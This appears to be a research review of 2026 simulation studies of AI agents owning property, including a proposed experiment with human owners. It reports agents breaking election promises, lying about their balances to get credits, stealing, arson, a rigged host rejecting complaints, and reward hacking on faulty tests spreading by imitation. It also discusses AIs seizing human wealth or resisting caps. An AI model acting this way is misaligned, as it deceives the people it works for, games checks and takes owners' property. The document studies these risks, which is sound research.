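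Trammell and Patel also suggest making people spend a minimum part of their wealth each year, as American law already requires of foundations. The rule would have less effect on AIs that own assets, because an AI could comply by buying itself more chips. It would slow the growth of AI wealth only if the money had to go to someone else.

A cap on AI holdings is probably the remedy most sensitive to timing. A cap of 30 percent of all wealth takes nothing from AIs if they own 5 percent, but if they already own 60 percent, it forces them to give up half their property, and they may fight to keep it. AIs might evade even an early cap, as medieval donors evaded the mortmain laws. AIs that obeyed the cap would gain nothing by earning more once they reached it, which would weaken both the economic case for letting them own property and their reason to keep the peace.

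## What experiments with AI agents show about property

In experiments published in 2026, AI agents earned, lent, stole and voted on resources in small simulated economies. The stakes were tiny, but the agents' behaviour is relevant to several of the arguments about AI owners.

### Trade, loans and broken promises

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether agents would develop an economy if nobody told them to trade or cooperate. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents and lasting up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to stay in the world and 0.08 for each call to its underlying model, and it dropped out permanently at zero. Three computer-security puzzles became available each day, and solving them, for 14, 22 and 34 units, was the only way to create new energy. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, each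 agent made about 23 calls a day, so one that gained no energy would run out in about eight days.

Zhang and Shang also ran a separate world without puzzles. Its agents held elections and sent 83 messages, but they never gave one another any energy. Zhang and Shang conclude that money and a way to send it weren't enough to start an economy without production. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single world, where every agent used up a separate quota of model calls while it still had energy, so a gift of energy wouldn't have saved any of them.

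With paid work available, agents in the 12 main worlds made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to an agent that couldn't pay the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients got through another day. Agents also made 18 loans, counting only cases where the borrower sent energy back within a day. Agents transferred only about 135 units in total, although they started with 2,736 and earned another 944. Two of the worlds had no transfers at all.

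In half of the main worlds, an elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, agents held the same elections but software assigned the puzzles at random. Giving the leader this power raised inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.025). The scale averages two Gini coefficients, one for the puzzles each agent has received so far and one for the energy it has left. Nearly all of the increase came from energy, and leaders gave themselves more of the puzzles. But the longest time an agent went without a puzzle was 1.5 days shorter than under random assignment, and puzzles went unassigned on fewer days.

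Candidates sometimes offered work in return for votes. One agent, A5, promised A4 a puzzle, won the election, gave the work to three others and later admitted to A4, "You were the one I cut." Across the 24 worlds, agents made 54 such promises, kept 15 and clearly broke two. The other 37 never had to be kept under Zhang and Shang's strict criteria, which require, for example, that the candidate win.

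In four more worlds, agents kept their energy balances but no longer needed energy to survive. They made one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. They still had 89 contested elections over who would assign the puzzles. If more capable AIs behaved similarly, making them rich wouldn't remove their interest in controlling the rules, although elections for the agents to contest were a recurring part of this simulation.

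The software prevented agents from taking each other's energy, so these worlds show how AIs behave when theft is impossible, but not whether they would respect property if they could steal it.

### Whose cottage is it?

To respect property, an AI has to decide who the owner is. In *Who Owns That?* (2026), Xiao, Wu and colleagues presented 42 ownership disputes to 108 people in China and 24 configurations of AI models. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants.

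In one dispute, the heir to a remote cottage still has the papers, but a newcomer who thought it was abandoned has lived there for many years and paid for repairs. The neighbours have come to regard the newcomer as the owner. The typical human answer gives the heir 89 points, while the typical model answer gives the heir 45.

The models generally split ownership more evenly than people did. On a scale from 0 (one claimant gets everything) to 1 (an equal split), models averaged 0.79 and people 0.51. With two claimants, those scores correspond to splits of about 76 to 24 and 89 to 11. Models also gave more weight to public recognition. Xiao and colleagues compared disputes in which others accepted a later holder as the owner with disputes in which they didn't. Models gave the holder 16 more points in the disputes with recognition, while people gave about 4 fewer. The disputes differed in other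 details too, so recognition may not explain the whole gap.

Models agreed with one another more than people did. Two models' answers overlapped by 83 percent on average, compared with 70 percent for two people. Models reached a shared judgment in 28 of the disputes and people in 18. AIs that already agree could settle on a common rule more easily. Judging by these answers, that rule might recognise several part-owners of the same thing and let an old title lapse once everybody treated someone else as the owner.

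Such a rule could work against humans. Suppose an AI runs a woman's company for forty years, until customers, banks and other AIs all treat the AI as the owner. She would then be in the same position as the heir to the cottage, and a judge who reasoned like the typical model would leave her with slightly less than half. AIs would have less reason to fear this precedent than one set by a complete seizure, because decades of work would support the new owner's claim.

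However, these answers about property such as cottages may not carry over to companies. The disputes mostly concern everyday objects, and the models had nothing to gain from their answers. Many legal systems also eventually give land to a long-term occupier, so the models may have absorbed a human legal idea that the survey participants didn't share.

### Theft and arson in towns run by AIs

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns, each with ten agents, for 15 days. Agents spent credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. Any agent could steal up to 10 credits at a time, punch another agent or set fire to a building. The instructions described these acts as crimes, but nobody enforced the law.

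| Model running the agents | Crime | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rose throughout | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | Little | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rose very quickly | 0, all dead within four days |
| A mixture of the four | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 3 |

Secure property and survival didn't go together. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes and all died, while the Gemini agents burned buildings for two weeks and all survived. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the logs and found that agents seem to have died from lack of energy rather than from crime.

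Insecure property didn't stop agents from paying one another either. Agents voluntarily transferred an average of 4.4 credits a day in the mixed town and 1.4 in the Gemini town, but only 0.8 in the Claude town, which had no crime. This doesn't fit well with the view that owners trade less when they fear theft. But the comparison covers only three towns, the transfers include gifts, and the agents had nothing like a factory to invest in.

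In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes, including 20 of the 24 thefts. Other agents behaved differently depending on their neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent twice burned down Kade's home and the library, and Kade then threatened the arsonist and stole its credits twice. These figures come from one representative run of each town. The broad outcomes were similar in repeated runs, but the numbers varied.

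The Claude agents never stole, but they sometimes got credits by lying. In 18 messages, from a handful of episodes, an agent begged for a credit and claimed to have none when the town's ledger showed that it had some. On the first day, the Claude town passed an "Inaction Tax" to redistribute credits from idle agents. Humans who lived on income from their assets would be obvious targets for such a tax. The vote is weak evidence about what AIs want, because the agent that proposed the tax had instructions to make idleness expensive, and 98 percent of the votes cast across all proposals in the town were in favour. But it does show that agents that never steal can still vote to take property from those who are idle.

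The instructions probably made crime more likely than it would be in ordinary use. They presented punching or intimidating others as ways to assert "social dominance" and so gain influence, and they suggested arson for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

### What enforcement changed

To find out whether enforcement would help, Hyland-Wood and colleagues built their own version of the town and filled it with Grok agents, because the original Grok town had been so violent. They ran it 79 times, for two or three simulated days each. They had helped design the record-keeping system they were testing, but they published their plans in advance and reported every run.

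When the software blocked every attempted crime, no crimes occurred, as the design guaranteed. Punishment after the fact worked less well. In the fairest test, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and offenders lost influence if a report was proven. With a signed record of every action, 92 percent of reports were proven, compared with 42 percent when proof depended on witnesses. Agents committed 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it, and most were intimidation, not theft.

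One agent, Anchor, committed 86 percent of these crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. After a penalty, the offender typically committed another crime within about an hour of simulated time. Anchor's instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict", so its persistence doesn't show that AIs in general ignore punishment. Intimidation also gained an agent more influence than it could expect to lose. Each act earned 80 points and a proven report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only a third of crimes. Even if every report were proven, the expected penalty would be about 69 points, so an agent that compared the two would have continued. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 without it, which suggests that better proof, or being told about it, deterred some of them.

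*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier simulation study, found a clearer effect. AI agents played people with realistic backgrounds and decided whether to shoplift. They stole less often when their instructions described harsher punishment. Each agent made only one choice, so the experiment couldn't show how agents respond to being punished.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then divided the town among three organisations and let one of them host the platform, keep the records and judge complaints. There were no crimes when the host was honest. When the host followed the researchers' script for cheating, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld 55 false accusations against innocent agents. The victims kept filing complaints, and no agent proposed expelling any of the host's agents. These agents did very little of the mutual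 policing that Guive Assadi suggests AIs might do.

The same cheating failed when each organisation checked every action for itself and an action went ahead only if the other organisations accepted it. Human owners might likewise be safer if they kept their own copy of a property register and could refuse changes to it. This would work well for digital tokens, which move only when the record changes, but less well for a power station, because someone who controls the building can use it regardless of the record.

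### Rule-breaking that spreads

AIs have reason to fear that their own property will be seized next only if one seizure makes others more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that another kind of rule-breaking, cheating on programming tasks, spreads very easily. In the study's 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each task came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were told not to write code designed only to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain the problem if the task was impossible.

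When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Among agents who could see a record of their teammates' work, 4 percent cheated if the record contained only honest work, and 94 percent did if it contained a cheat marked as accepted. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

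The timing of warnings mattered a great deal. After an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record didn't yet show a ruling on the earlier cheat, compared with 82 percent if it showed that the cheat had been accepted. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

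If theft spread in the same way, an AI that saw others take human property would have good reason to worry about its own property. That would strengthen Assadi's case if AIs saw the danger in time to prevent the first seizure. But many AIs might join in instead of resisting, and imitators might keep taking property even if a court later returned what was first seized.

However, the analogy is loose, because the cheats let agents pass an otherwise impossible test and had no victim who might retaliate. How far the habit spreads beyond the original task is also unclear. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 percent, compared with 32 percent of other agents), but in the large networks all 3,055 agents who attempted a second problem followed the rules. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in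 all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid's experiments can't show whether AIs that had accepted theft from humans would go on to steal from other AIs, because the experiments include only one kind of rule-breaking and no owners.

### A test with human owners

No human had property at stake in these experiments. The largest possible theft was 10 credits, no simulation lasted more than 25 simulated days, and agents could not build up a business over decades or copy themselves to outnumber the other owners. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether AI owners would leave human owners alone, but researchers could test this more directly with existing models.

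Suppose each town has 20 AI agents and five human participants. Machines are the town's only wealth. The humans together start with a fifth of them, and at the end they receive real money in proportion to what they still own. The AIs do work that software can check, and they can invest their earnings in more machines. The humans do no work and collect rent. A majority of the AIs can change any rule, including who may own machines, and the software carries out the decision without the humans being able to resist.

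The agents' instructions should explain the voting procedure without mentioning theft, dominance or survival. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, warn that experiments which tell agents what to care about can't show what the agents would have cared about anyway.

Some towns would replace the idle humans with retired AIs, and others would give the human owners or the AI owners work to do. Comparing the towns would show where the agents draw the line:

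| Whose machines the agents take | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Idle humans' and retired AIs' | They protect only productive owners |
| Idle and working humans' | They protect only AIs |
| Only idle humans' | They protect anyone who is either productive or an AI |
| Nobody's | Something protects every owner |

The most informative step would be imposing a seizure. In half the towns, chosen at random, the software would give all the human-owned machines to the AIs halfway through. Researchers would then see whether the AIs invested less and started taking machines from one another. This would measure how much seizing human property endangers the AIs' own property. As in the earlier calculation, the AIs would lose on average if the added risk exceeded the humans' share of wealth, here 20 percent.

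Suppose an AI owner's chance of later losing everything rises from 10 to 30 percent after a seizure. Researchers following one randomly chosen owner in each town would need about 60 towns with a seizure and 60 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Zhang and Shang's main comparison had six worlds on each side.

Even if the risk rose, humans would be safe only if the AIs foresaw it. In the towns without an imposed seizure, researchers could see whether the agents voted to leave human property alone. Anagnou and Salge propose removing agents' ability to reward or punish one another, to see whether a pattern of behaviour depends on it. If agents still respected human property when nobody could retaliate, fear of retaliation would not be the reason, and their training would be a more likely one. Anagnou and Salge also recommend repeating a simulation many times under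 similar conditions. If some towns protected humans while nearly identical ones dispossessed them, the outcome would depend heavily on early events.

Two further variations would test Assadi's replies to his critics. In one, more capable agents would replace the original ones partway through, so every AI would expect to live on its savings. In the other, humans and AIs would own the machines through joint companies, which would make it harder to take property from humans alone.

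Bad results would be easier to interpret than good ones. If the AIs took human property even when doing so endangered their own, relying on their self-interest would be unwise. If they left it alone, the reason might only be that they recognised a test or that their developers had trained them to treat people well. Repeating the experiment with models that lacked this training would help show whether the good behaviour came from self-interest or from training that a later developer might fail to reproduce.
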